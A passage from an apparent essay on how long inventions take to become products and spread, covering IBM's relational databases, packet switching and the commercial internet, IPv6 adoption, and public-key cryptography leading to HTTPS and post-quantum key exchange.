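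The date of widespread use is much less certain. In 1999 the National Research Council wrote that much of the database market, then worth about $8 billion a year, was relational, but it gave no share. Relational databases probably made up less than half the market before DB2, since Stu Schuster, who worked at the company that sold Ingres, recalled that nobody could compete with IBM on IBM's own machines. Sales then grew fast, and Sybase, founded in 1984, was selling at a rate of $1 billion a year after about nine years. Relational databases therefore probably reached half the market between 1983 and 1999, 13 to 29 years after Codd's paper. Sales figures alone could not narrow this to a single year, because a company could buy a relational database for new work and leave its old records in IMS.

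### Why IBM took so long

IBM employed Codd and built System R, yet it released SQL/DS two years after Oracle came out. One explanation is that relational databases ran too slowly to sell. Another is that IBM was protecting IMS, its established database product.

IBM had good reason to protect IMS, which brought in a great deal of hardware sales. According to the National Research Council, IBM reacted to outside interest in Codd's paper by declaring IMS its only strategic database product, which left Codd open to criticism for working against company goals. Sharon Codd, who worked at IBM and later married him, remembered "total opposition" from the company's development and marketing divisions. Blasgen said that in about 1975 the division that ran the San Jose site stopped the laboratory from issuing a press release about System R.

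The technical doubts were serious as well. Bob Yost, who was working with the IMS developers when he saw Codd's work in about 1970, recalled thinking that nothing would come of it for at least ten years. Berkeley had no older product to protect, yet its project also began in 1973 and Stonebraker did not start a company until 1980. Protecting IMS therefore explains little of the time before 1977, when IBM had a complete prototype running at a customer's site.

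The four years after that are harder to explain by performance alone. In his notes from an early planning meeting, Blasgen gave March 1979 as the shipping date for IBM's relational products, the same year Oracle came to market. They came out about three years late. Some of this delay looks like ordinary trouble in a large company. IBM had spent years on a vast project called Future System, which was to include relational databases, and then abandoned it. DB2 grew out of another ambitious project, Eagle, which started as a successor to IMS. When reviewers from IBM's development laboratory examined System R's code, they counted hundreds of defects because it did not follow the company's naming rules.

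Query by Example is better evidence that IBM neglected relational products. This relational database had paying customers in the 1970s, but Zloof's small research group had to support it, and IBM withdrew it when the group could not. The development divisions had the staff to support a product but were working on other projects.

Blasgen was convinced that IBM would have ignored System R if the researchers had not published their work. He had also managed the 801, an early design for a simpler and faster kind of processor. His team published nothing about it, and he recalled that IBM saw the opportunity only after another company, Sun, adopted the approach. But publication helped IBM's competitors too. A journal reviewer insisted that the System R team print the full grammar of SQL, which made the language easier to copy. Ellison called Chamberlin to ask for System R's error codes so that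 Oracle's would match, but IBM refused.

The National Research Council says that the threat of competing products, including one from the German company Software AG, forced IBM to develop SQL/DS. Blasgen denied that Oracle played any part in this. Both accounts could be true, since Oracle was still tiny and Software AG was an established competitor.

Most of these witnesses built or sold relational databases, and they were speaking decades later about a contest they had won. IMS managers might have given better reasons for waiting, such as customers' reluctance to rewrite working programs. Even if the witnesses are right about IBM's motives, IMS accounts for only part of the delay. Oracle's release date suggests that IBM could have been on the market about two years sooner. IMS delayed IBM by four years at most, and even that assumes IBM could have sold System R as soon as Pratt & Whitney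 installed it. Most of the other seven to nine years went into understanding Codd's idea and making it work.

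## From packet switching to the commercial internet

Packet switching went on sale twice, in very different forms. In 1975 an American company, Telenet, began selling businesses a cheaper way to reach distant computers over its own packet network. The internet also uses packet switching, but its main American backbone was a government network until 1995 and was closed to ordinary business traffic for most of its life. Paul Baran published the idea in 1964, so the lag is 11 years to Telenet's service and 31 to the end of the government backbone. Telenet's customers did not get the internet, whereas the early customers for relational databases bought much the same thing as the later ones. The lag for packet switching therefore depends on whether the product is taken to be a service like Telenet's or the commercial internet.

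### Sharing a line

Telephone networks in the 1960s reserved a path for each call. The exchanges connected a series of lines between the two telephones, and nobody else could use that capacity until the callers hung up, even while both were silent. This worked well for speech, which has to arrive at a steady pace, but poorly for computers. Someone at a terminal types a line, waits, reads the answer and thinks, so a reserved line may be idle 90 per cent of the time.

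A packet network sends messages in blocks called packets, each with a header that contains the destination's address. Each switch along the way stores a packet until all of it has arrived, checks it for errors, and passes it on when the next line is free. Packets from many users take turns on the same line, without the network reserving capacity for any one user.

Suppose that 35 people want to use a link. Each needs a tenth of its capacity while sending, and each sends a tenth of the time. With reserved circuits the link can serve only ten of them, and on average nine tenths of its capacity goes to waste. With packets it can serve all 35. On average 3.5 people are sending at once, and the link runs short only when 11 or more are. If people send independently of each other, the chance of that at any moment is:

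```
P(11 or more) = sum, for k = 11 to 35, of C(35, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(35 − k)
              ≈ 0.0004
```

Here C(35, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 35. Demand therefore exceeds capacity about 1/2,400 of the time, and a switch then briefly stores the extra packets in its memory. The calculation fails if people do not act independently. If all 35 start sending at nine o'clock, for example, the queue grows and everyone's packets are delayed.

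### Baran and Davies

Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, wanted a network that would survive a nuclear attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), he proposed connecting each switch to several neighbours and sending all data in standard blocks of perhaps 1,024 bits. He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 switches and found that it needed only three or four times the minimum number of links to withstand very heavy damage.

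Each switch would choose routes for itself, because an enemy could destroy a central office. Each block carried a count of the times a switch had passed it on. If blocks from a station reached a switch with a count of seven on one line and nine on another, the first line was the shorter way to that station, so the switch would use it for blocks going there. If that line was busy or destroyed, the switch would immediately use the second. Baran tested this on a simulated network of 49 switches that started with empty routing tables. Within a second of simulated time, the network was routing blocks efficiently.

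The best publication date for the idea is 1964, when RAND released the full design in 11 volumes and Baran made the main argument available to any engineer in a March journal article. Baran had briefed Air Force audiences in 1961, but not the public. *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962), an earlier RAND paper, also described a data network built from unreliable links, and counting from it would add two years to every lag.

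Donald Davies, a computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), had the same idea independently in 1965. He was interested in time-sharing computers, which serve many people at once by giving each a short slice of processing time. According to History of Computer Communications' *Donald Davies*, he held a seminar that November with visitors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had built the most influential of these machines. He learned of Baran's work only after presenting his own.

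Davies (1966), in *Proposal for a Digital Communication Network*, gave packets their name. He wanted customers to pay for the data they sent rather than the time they stayed connected, so that nobody had to hurry. The network would rarely delay a packet by more than a tenth of a second. It would work best over digital telephone lines, which were not yet common, but he thought slower links would be enough for a useful start. He was less sure how to find customers. He wrote that nobody would build a large network without proof of demand, but that people could not ask for the right service until they knew what was technically possible.

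### From the ARPANET to Telenet

Larry Roberts managed the ARPANET for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). He learned of the NPL design at a 1967 symposium and adopted parts of it, according to *Packet Switching*, a history of the British work. The ARPANET had four nodes in December 1969. NPL's own network was operating by 1970 but had only one switch, so it could not test whether packets could be routed through several. The ARPANET is therefore the better choice for the working prototype, which dates the prototype to five years after Baran's reports.

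By 1971 ARPA had a working network but no legal authority to run a communications service. History of Computer Communications' *Commercializing Arpanet 1972* describes Roberts's attempts to give the network away. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, turned him down. Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the contractor that had built the network's switches, did not want to deal with the Federal Communications Commission. Three BBN employees who had studied the opportunity left in frustration to start their own company. BBN then recruited Roberts to run a subsidiary, Telenet, which applied to the commission in October 1972. The breakaway company never raised enough money and faded away.

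Gilmore (2019), whose employer was one of Telenet's first users, writes in *inter-network communication history* that the service began in August 1975. Crocker (2019), in a reply under the same title, writes that Telenet sold dial-up access to remote computers at a much lower price. A company's staff and business partners could enter orders or read electronic mail on its central computer from another city. General Telephone bought Telenet for about $58 million in 1979, and Datapro's *Communications Perspectives* (1989) called it hugely profitable and the largest public data network in the United States.

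Telenet may not have been the first commercial packet carrier. Roberts, Mathison and Walker (2012), who had all worked for Telenet, call it the first *regulated* one in *The history of telenet and the commercialization of packet switching*. Crocker mentions that Tymnet had offered the same kind of dial-up service earlier. If Tymnet counts, the lag is a few years shorter than 11 years.

The British Post Office's experimental packet service does not change the date. It opened fully to users in April 1977, but it sent them only dummy bills, and at first each of its switching units failed about once every 90 minutes.

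### Joining the networks

Telenet connected its customers to computers on its own network. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn had published a method for joining separate packet networks in May 1974, more than a year before Telenet launched. Their paper, *A Protocol for Packet Network Intercommunication*, proposed machines called gateways that would pass packets from one network to the next. Every packet would carry an address that meant the same thing on every network. The sending and receiving computers would check that all the packets had arrived and resend any that had not, so a network could join without changing how it worked internally. Engineers later split the method into two protocols, TCP for checking delivery and IP for addressing.

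The ARPANET changed to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. In *IPv6* (2026), Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, describes the switch as a "flag day", on which the operators shut down every node and restarted it with the new protocol. The old protocol's eight-bit addresses allowed 256 nodes, while TCP/IP's 32-bit addresses allowed about 4.3 billion. The network could switch in a day because it was small and the Defense Department could order everyone on it to comply.

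### What held back an open market

Telephone companies were the first obstacle, because they owned the lines. In the mid-1960s AT&T and Western Union refused to lease lines to Bunker-Ramo, which wanted to carry messages between brokers' offices. History of Computer Communications reports that they argued existing tariffs did not allow it, and Bunker-Ramo had to launch a reduced service. Telenet avoided this problem by becoming a regulated carrier itself, but it still leased its lines from AT&T.

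The British Post Office showed polite interest when Davies lectured to its staff in 1966. Data was a tiny business compared with telephone calls, and the Post Office already faced a large bill for new telephone exchanges. Like most telephone authorities, it preferred reserved circuits for data as well as calls. In 1974 it invited bids for a circuit-switched data network, and packet switching got more attention only after none of the bids proved economic. But these doubts cannot explain a delay until 1995, because the telephone authorities of several countries were building their own packet networks by the late 1970s.

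Those authorities wanted a standard that suited them, and their international committee ratified X.25 in October 1976. An X.25 network connects two users before any data flows and delivers the packets in order. TCP/IP leaves that work to the users' computers. X.25 was a natural choice for a company that ran the whole network and billed for each call. According to the IT History Society's *Tribute to Larry Roberts*, written by someone who helped develop the standard, X.25 networks were the only international public data service on sale from 1976 until 1993. Many governments also backed a third set of standards, Open Systems Interconnection, during the 1980s. A company that bought TCP/IP equipment then was taking a risk, whereas X.25 already met the need for cheap access to a distant computer.

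Public ownership kept most companies off the networks that used TCP/IP. Of the ARPANET's 46 nodes in June 1974, government agencies had 20 and companies had five. Baran led a study for ARPA on what to do with the network, and in January 1974 he recommended a consortium that any carrier could join. The Defense Department instead transferred the ARPANET to its own communications agency in July 1975. Telenet, which used the ARPANET's technology and was backed by private investors, opened a month later.

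The next large network was also public. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American university research, started NSFNET in the mid-1980s to link campuses with its supercomputer centres. NSFNET's acceptable use policy limited the backbone, its long-distance part, to open research and education. A chemist at a drug company could use it to discuss a paper with a professor, but the company could not use it to take orders.

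The first companies to sell internet connections to the public appeared in about 1989. The ban on business traffic over NSFNET, the largest backbone, made their service less useful. But it also brought them customers, because firms had to pay somebody else to carry that traffic. The companies built their own backbones and in 1991 set up an exchange to pass traffic to each other without using NSFNET. The NSF announced in December 1992 that it would stop paying for a general-purpose backbone, and it retired the NSFNET backbone in April 1995. By then the Web was giving millions of people a reason to connect.

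Of these obstacles, the use policy most clearly affected the dates, but only in the last few years, and it cannot explain the decade before NSFNET existed. Private companies might not have opened a TCP/IP network any sooner without the government's involvement. The National Research Council credits funding from ARPA in the 1960s and 1970s, and later from the NSF, with shaping the internet, so the agencies that kept businesses off the network had also paid to develop it.

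### Eleven years or 31

| Start | End | Lag in years | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran's reports, 1964 | ARPANET, 1969 | 5 | How soon did packet switching work? |
| Baran's reports, 1964 | Telenet, 1975 | 11 | How soon could a customer buy it? |
| Baran's reports, 1964 | NSFNET backbone retired, 1995 | 31 | How long before private companies ran the whole American internet? |
| TCP paper, 1974 | First internet providers, about 1989 | 15 | How soon could a customer buy an internet connection? |

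The 11-year figure is the lag from published idea to first commercial product. Telenet sold outside customers the kind of service Baran and Davies had described, in which users with occasional traffic share lines. Davies had designed his network mainly for people using distant computers from terminals.

The 31-year figure is useful for showing how long packet switching took to change ordinary business, but it is a poor measure of how long an invention takes to become a product. It spans two inventions, because Baran's reports don't explain how to join networks that belong to different owners. It also ends in 1995 with a change in who ran the backbone, about six years after companies began selling internet connections and before use was widespread. About half of American adults were online by 2000, 36 years after Baran's reports and 26 after the TCP paper.

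Under the rule proposed for hypertext, the internet's lag starts in 1974 and lasts 15 years. This is longer than Telenet's lag, even though packet switching already worked in 1974. Telenet only had to build its own network and find customers, while an internet provider was selling access to other people's networks, most of which did not allow its customers' business traffic.

### IPv6

Since the early 1990s, engineers have been trying to replace the internet's protocol again, as they did in 1983. By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and one forecast was that an important block of its addresses would run out in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, chose a replacement in 1994. The new version, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses but otherwise works much like the existing one, IPv4. *The IPv6 Transition* (Huston, 2024) dates the first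 complete specification of IPv6 to December 1998. *Whatever happened to IPv6?* (Huston, 2025) recalls that in the early 1990s nobody could imagine the transition taking more than five years.

The move to IPv6 is still unfinished. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that the share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10 per cent. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 42 per cent for April 2026. APNIC measures how many people *can* use IPv6 and weights each country by its number of internet users. National figures vary from 73 per cent in France to 10 per cent in Spain.

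These are shares of users, and the share of traffic may be very different. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, points out that IPv6 made up only about 10 per cent of the traffic at a large internet exchange in Seattle. That figure probably understates IPv6's share of all internet traffic. Jordi Palet argues in a comment on APNIC's article that the big video and content companies have adopted IPv6 and keep copies of their material inside internet providers' own networks, so much of their traffic never crosses an exchange. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann (2026), in *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption*, stress that the usual measures each capture something different, and that Google's covers only one company.

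By Google's measure, IPv6 took 27 years to go from specification to widespread use. It has not yet reached widespread use by APNIC's measure, so there the case is censored, with a lag of more than 27 years.

The main technical reason is that a computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Davies had warned in 1966 that networks are hard to improve because new equipment has to work with everything already installed. A provider that adopts IPv6 must keep running IPv4, and pay for both, until nearly everyone else has switched. Huston adds that IPv6 was no faster and no more secure, so the provider gained little by moving early. Software developers, equipment makers and internet providers each had reason to wait for the others. Nobody could order them all to switch on the same day, because by then the internet had no single owner.

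Address sharing made the shortage of IPv4 addresses much less urgent. A home router gives the family's phones and laptops private addresses that work only inside the house. When a laptop requests a page, the router substitutes its own public address and attaches a number that it uses to return the reply to the right device. A household could do this without waiting for anyone else. By 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about three billion IPv4 addresses. The price of an address fell after 2021 and held steady at $26 to $42 throughout 2024, which suggests that addresses had not become desperately scarce.

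The timing of IPv6's growth also suggests that cost and need mattered more than design quality. Early users had to wrap IPv6 packets in IPv4 packets to cross IPv4 networks, and with one common method 20 to 30 per cent of connections failed. In 2011 the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out, and at about the same time new 4G mobile networks made it possible to run both versions at no extra cost. IPv6's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2012 to 17.4 per cent at the start of 2018. APNIC considers the slow pace reasonable, since older providers wanted a return on the IPv4 networks they had paid for. Newer providers such as Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile company, had no such investment and built mainly on IPv6.

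Huston extended the trend since 2020 in a straight line, which put the end of the transition in late 2045. He attaches little weight to the exact year, because the projection depends on the recent trend continuing. He also doubts that the transition has to finish at all, because the internet has worked for so long without giving every device its own address.

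## From public-key cryptography to an encrypted web

Public-key cryptography reached the market fairly quickly and then took more than two decades to spread. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, programs based on it were on sale about ten years later, and Netscape built it into a web browser in 1994. Browsers did not load half of all web pages over encrypted connections until about the start of 2017. The product worked throughout that time, so this case is useful for studying what delays the adoption of a finished invention.

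### Sharing a key with a stranger

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed the same key, a secret number that both scrambled and unscrambled the text. Somebody had to carry the key between them by a safe route. Each pair needed its own key, so 1,000 people who all wanted to write to each other privately needed 499,500 keys (1,000 × 999 / 2). Armies and banks could pay for couriers, but a shop on the Web cannot send a courier to every new customer.

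In public-key cryptography, each person has two matching keys. They publish one and keep the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key, but only the matching private key will decrypt it. The 1,000 people now need 1,000 pairs of keys, and nobody has to send a private key to anyone else.

The best-known system is RSA, which takes its name from Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its keys come from two prime numbers. With 3 and 11, the steps are:

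1. Multiply the primes: 3 × 11 = 33.
2. Subtract one from each and multiply again: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. Choose a public exponent that has no factor in common with 20, such as 3.
4. Find a private exponent that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Since 3 × 7 = 21, it is 7.

The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To encrypt the message 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. The receiver does the same with the power 7:

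```
Encrypt: 4^3  = 64             = 1 × 33 + 31             → 31
Decrypt: 31^7 = 27,512,614,111 = 833,715,579 × 33 + 4    → 4
```

Together the two steps raise the message to the power 21. Because 21 is one more than a multiple of 20, the remainder is always the original message. An eavesdropper who knows 33 and 3 could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into its primes. Splitting 33 is trivial, but the work grows fast with the size of the number, and keys in common use have 617 digits or more.

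Diffie and Hellman's own method lets two computers agree on a key in public. Suppose a browser and a shop both use the numbers 2 and 13, which anyone may know. The browser secretly picks 5, works out 2^5 = 32 and sends the remainder after dividing by 13, which is 6. The shop secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 2^7 = 128, which is 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power 5, the shop raises 6 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 7 after dividing by 13. They can use this shared number as the key for ordinary, faster encryption. An eavesdropper sees only 2, 13, 6 and 11, and cannot work out the key from them if the numbers used are large enough.

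Neither method proves who is at the other end, so an impostor could send the browser his own public key and pose as the shop. Websites therefore need a certificate, a statement that a key belongs to a particular web address. A company called a certificate authority checks the claim and signs the certificate with its own private key, and the browser checks the signature with the authority's public key. Certificates later became one of the main costs of encrypting a website.

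### The secret invention and the public one

James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he had no practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out the Diffie–Hellman exchange soon afterwards. GCHQ revealed none of this until December 1997.

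Diffie and Hellman's paper, *New Directions in Cryptography*, published in November 1976, contained a complete method for agreeing on a key but described public-key encryption only as a goal. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found their encryption system in 1977, circulated it that year and published it in a journal in February 1978.

The lag here runs from 1976, when the idea was published, because GCHQ's earlier papers, like Engelbart's notebook entry on the mouse, were not public. Counting from Ellis would add six years in which no company could have acted on the idea. Counting from the underlying science would make the lag much longer. The National Research Council points out that public-key cryptography rests on number theory, a branch of mathematics that had no applications for hundreds of years.

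### From mail programs to browsers

The inventors of RSA founded RSA Data Security in 1982. By about 1986 it was selling MailSafe, a program for encrypting messages and files. A few makers of encryption hardware had offered public-key options before that. Lotus Notes, an office program for mail and shared documents, brought RSA to large companies from 1989. The first commercial product therefore came at most ten years after the idea was published.

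In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Its users had to create keys, exchange them and decide which ones to trust. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes with a later version, only a third signed and encrypted a message correctly. Most email users never adopted PGP or anything like it, so encrypted email of this kind is still a censored case after more than 30 years.

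Netscape's browser and server software did that work for users through a protocol called SSL. The two programs checked the certificate, agreed on a key and encrypted the page. Web traffic sent this way is called HTTPS, and SSL's successor is TLS. *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, dates Netscape's introduction of HTTPS to 25 years earlier, which fits the release of the company's first browser in December 1994.

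### When encryption passed half

The best measurements come from browsers. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) used anonymous counts from Chrome and Firefox up to February 2017. By then a majority of desktop browsing was encrypted on every measure in the paper, after a rise of more than ten percentage points during 2016. ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, puts the encrypted share of browsing worldwide at 39 per cent in September 2015, when it issued its first certificates. The encrypted share of desktop browsing therefore passed half between those dates, probably in late 2016 or early 2017.

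Google's figures for Chrome are the longest series for the years since. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes how HTTPS use climbed, then levelled off in about 2020. The most recent figure comes from TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites.

| Date | Encrypted share | What was measured |
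|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Chrome page loads, by operating system |
| February 2017 | Over 50% | Desktop browsing in Chrome and Firefox |
| 2019 | 72–95% | Chrome page loads, by operating system |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Chrome page loads |
| October 2025 | 95% | Chrome page loads on Windows |
| July 2026 | 98.6% | Requests from people, on Cloudflare's network |

The jump between 2019 and 2020 is partly due to a difference in which platforms were counted. The range for 2020 must leave out Linux, because the encrypted share of Chrome browsing there was only 84 per cent even in 2025. Much of the remaining unencrypted browsing goes to private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use. Nobody owns that address, so no authority can issue a certificate for it. Excluding private addresses raises the Linux figure to nearly 97 per cent.

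The date of the halfway point also depends on the measure. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which is encrypted, and read the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is encrypted. Bob returns to Google after each result, so half of his page loads are encrypted. The choice of measure mattered in February 2017, when Chrome users on Android loaded fewer than half of their pages over HTTPS on one measure and spent less than half of their time on encrypted pages. On Windows, 63 per cent of page loads in the United States were encrypted on the stricter measure, but only 36 per cent in Japan and 29 per cent in South Korea.

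HTTPS was much less common among websites than among page loads. Of about a million sites that Felt and colleagues tested, 40 per cent could use HTTPS and only 10 per cent used it by default. Mirian, Savage and Voelker (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, explain that the minority of sites that had switched were popular ones, which received most of the visits.

| Start | End | Lag in years |
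|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's paper, 1976 | MailSafe, about 1986 | 10 |
| Diffie and Hellman's paper, 1976 | Netscape's browser, 1994 | 18 |
| Netscape's browser, 1994 | Half of desktop page loads, about the start of 2017 | 22 |
| Diffie and Hellman's paper, 1976 | Half of desktop page loads, about the start of 2017 | 40 |

The 22-year figure assumes that every web page should be encrypted, which few people believed in 1994. Aas and colleagues write that Netscape's HTTPS was mainly for payments and passwords. Online shops were routinely encrypting their payment pages by the late 1990s, so the lag for payments was probably about five years, although no one seems to have measured what share of those pages were encrypted. Part of the 22 years was the time people took to decide that news articles and recipes needed protection too.

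### What held back the encrypted web

Two of the obstacles usually blamed for the delay were gone by the end of 2000. One was the US government's export rules, which controlled strong encryption as if it were a weapon, so Netscape's export version used keys of only 40 bits. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one of those keys in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000. They had made encryption weaker but not less common, since a page sent with a 40-bit key was still encrypted.

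The RSA patent expired in September 2000. It had applied only in the United States, because the inventors had published before they filed. The patent mattered more before 1994, because Zimmermann had no licence for it, which kept PGP in legal difficulty. He was also under criminal investigation over the export rules for about three years. Most page loads were still unencrypted 15 years after the patent expired, though use of the encrypted web should have surged soon after 2000 if the patent or the export rules had been holding it back.

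The processing load of encryption remained an obstacle for longer. In the 1990s the RSA calculation at the start of each connection could use up much of a web server's capacity, and busy sites bought special hardware for it. By 2010 the load was no longer a good reason to delay encryption. Google encrypted Gmail for everyone that January, and its engineers reported that the change needed no extra machines and took less than 1 per cent of the processor load. Small sites had a related problem for a few more years. Many shared an internet address, and some older browsers could not tell a server which site they wanted before it had to present a certificate. Each of those sites therefore needed its own address, at a time when addresses were running short.

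Certificates were a heavier burden for small sites. According to Aas and colleagues, the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year in 2015 for a certificate covering one domain, and $766 for one covering all its subdomains. One company had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but charged to cancel them. The work may have put people off more than the price. An administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, wait for the certificate and install it, which often took over an hour, and repeat the process every year or so. A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that only 45 per cent of certificates were set up correctly, and 13 per cent were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, also blamed technical complexity and poor economic incentives for the delay.

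Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the work of getting and renewing them. A program on the web server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain, and installs the certificate. The proof typically involves placing a code at an address that Let's Encrypt chooses. Certificates last 90 days, and the program renews them before they expire. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, and hosting companies were using it to encrypt all their customers' sites without the customers having to do anything.

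The timing and the numbers do not support crediting Let's Encrypt with pushing the Web past half encrypted. In March 2017, just after desktop browsing had passed that mark, its certificates protected only 0.44 per cent of new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. The share was still under 4 per cent in 2019. Let's Encrypt had spread mostly among small sites, which are numerous but get few visits, and its effect on those was large. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that had stayed among the million most popular. The number without encryption fell from about 62,000 in 2015 to 20,000 in 2019, by which time 30,000 were using Let's Encrypt. Some of the 30,000 were already encrypted and had switched from another authority.

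The popular sites could always have spared $178 and an hour's work, but they saw little reason to encrypt pages that didn't involve money or passwords. That began to change in 2010, when a free program called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over the Facebook accounts of people on the same wireless network. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's documents revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic by American and British agencies. Felt and colleagues write that industry-wide efforts to promote HTTPS followed public attention to tampering and surveillance, and that many large sites responded. Of 100 leading non-Google sites, 24 used HTTPS by default in February 2016 and 44 did a year later.

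Weak demand is therefore the best explanation for the slow progress of the large sites, which determined when more than half of page loads were encrypted. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to Snowden's 2013 leaks. The browser counts that Felt and colleagues published begin in 2014, so they cannot show whether growth sped up in 2013. Large sites also had other motives, including new browser features that worked only over HTTPS and a small advantage in Google's search rankings.

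Most of the direct pressure from browsers came too late to explain how the encrypted share of page loads reached half. Chrome and Firefox began warning people about entering passwords and card numbers on unencrypted pages in early 2017. Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) dates Chrome's "Not Secure" label for unencrypted sites to 2018 and its preference for HTTPS in the address bar to 2021. These measures may have helped raise the share from about half to over 95 per cent. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). Google could do this only because so few such sites were left; in 2015 the same warning would have interrupted more than half of all page loads.

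Sites could also adopt Let's Encrypt without waiting for anyone else, unlike IPv6 or rival free schemes such as DANE. DANE, published in 2012, would have let site owners list their keys in the internet's directory of domain names without paying an authority. No major browser supported it, so sites gained nothing by adopting it, and browser makers had no reason to add support while no sites used it. Let's Encrypt arranged for an established authority to vouch for its certificates, so nearly every browser accepted them from the first day.

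### Replacing the key exchange

The Web is now changing its encryption again, and much faster. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have such a computer. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for ML-KEM, a replacement that should resist quantum computers.

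ML-KEM relies on equations with small errors in them. A set of exact equations such as 2x + 3y = 13 is easy to solve, but when there are hundreds of unknowns and each answer has a small random error added, finding the original values becomes extremely hard. The receiver publishes equations like these and keeps the solution secret. The sender uses them to hide a random key, which only somebody with the solution can recover. Browsers generally combine ML-KEM with a modern form of the Diffie–Hellman exchange, so an attacker has to break both.

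InfoQ (2025) reports that quantum-resistant key exchange protected 29 per cent of human-generated traffic at the start of 2025. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that this share passed half in the last week of October. All the published shares come from Cloudflare's network.

| Date | Quantum-resistant share | Traffic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 29% | From people |
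| End of October 2025 | Just over 50% | From people |
| April 2026 | Over 65% | From people |
| September 2026 | About 70% | From browsers |
| July to September 2025 | 32% | All requests, including bots |
| July to September 2026 | 57% | All requests, including bots |

The April figure is from Cloudflare (2026). The figures that include bots are from TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). They took longer to pass half, perhaps because many bots don't update automatically.

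Going from the standard to half of this traffic took only 14 months, but the standard is not one of the four dates. In 2022 Cloudflare turned on an earlier version for all the sites it serves, so the lag from first commercial product to widespread use was about three years. The research is much older. In 1978 Robert McEliece proposed an encryption system that is still thought to resist quantum computers, although its public keys are inconveniently large. Oded Regev published the equations-with-errors problem behind ML-KEM in 2005, and Google began testing quantum-resistant key exchange in Chrome in 2016. Reaching half of traffic took 47 years from McEliece's proposal and 20 years from Regev's paper.

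The last stage was short because a few companies could make the change for everyone else. A browser starts a secure connection by listing the methods it supports, and the server picks one that it also supports. Google or Mozilla could therefore add the new method in a routine browser update, and if a server did not recognise it, the connection used the old one. Cloudflare added the new method on the server side for millions of websites, and neither users nor site owners had to buy, install or understand anything.

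heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the growth in post-quantum encryption to browser updates, since Cloudflare's side had been ready since October 2022. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* lists Chrome and Edge from version 131 and Firefox from version 132, all released in late 2024, among the browsers that support it. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare on the top internet trends* (2025) reports that the share jumped as soon as Apple turned the method on by default in an iPhone update. WhatsApp had earlier spread encrypted messaging through updates to its app. When it finished adding end-to-end encryption in April 2016, about a billion people got the kind of protection that PGP had offered since 1991, most of them without doing anything.

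Progress is slower where each site owner has to act. Cloudflare's network stands between the visitor and the website's own server, so a page usually crosses two separate connections. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) reports that about 15 per cent of Cloudflare's customers' own servers supported the new method in September 2026. This figure counts a busy server and an idle one equally, while the 70 per cent figure counts requests, so it does not show that most visits lose their protection halfway. Still, it suggests that the change might have been slower if it had depended on individual site owners. Cloudflare's figures for browsers also overstate progress across the Web as a whole, since every site on its network supports the method and many others may not.

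The comparison with HTTPS is not entirely fair, because Netscape's customers were adding encryption to sites that had none, whereas the new key exchange replaced one part of a system nearly every site already used. Its three years show how fast a few companies can upgrade software they already control. A new product that people have to choose, pay for or set up may still spread slowly.

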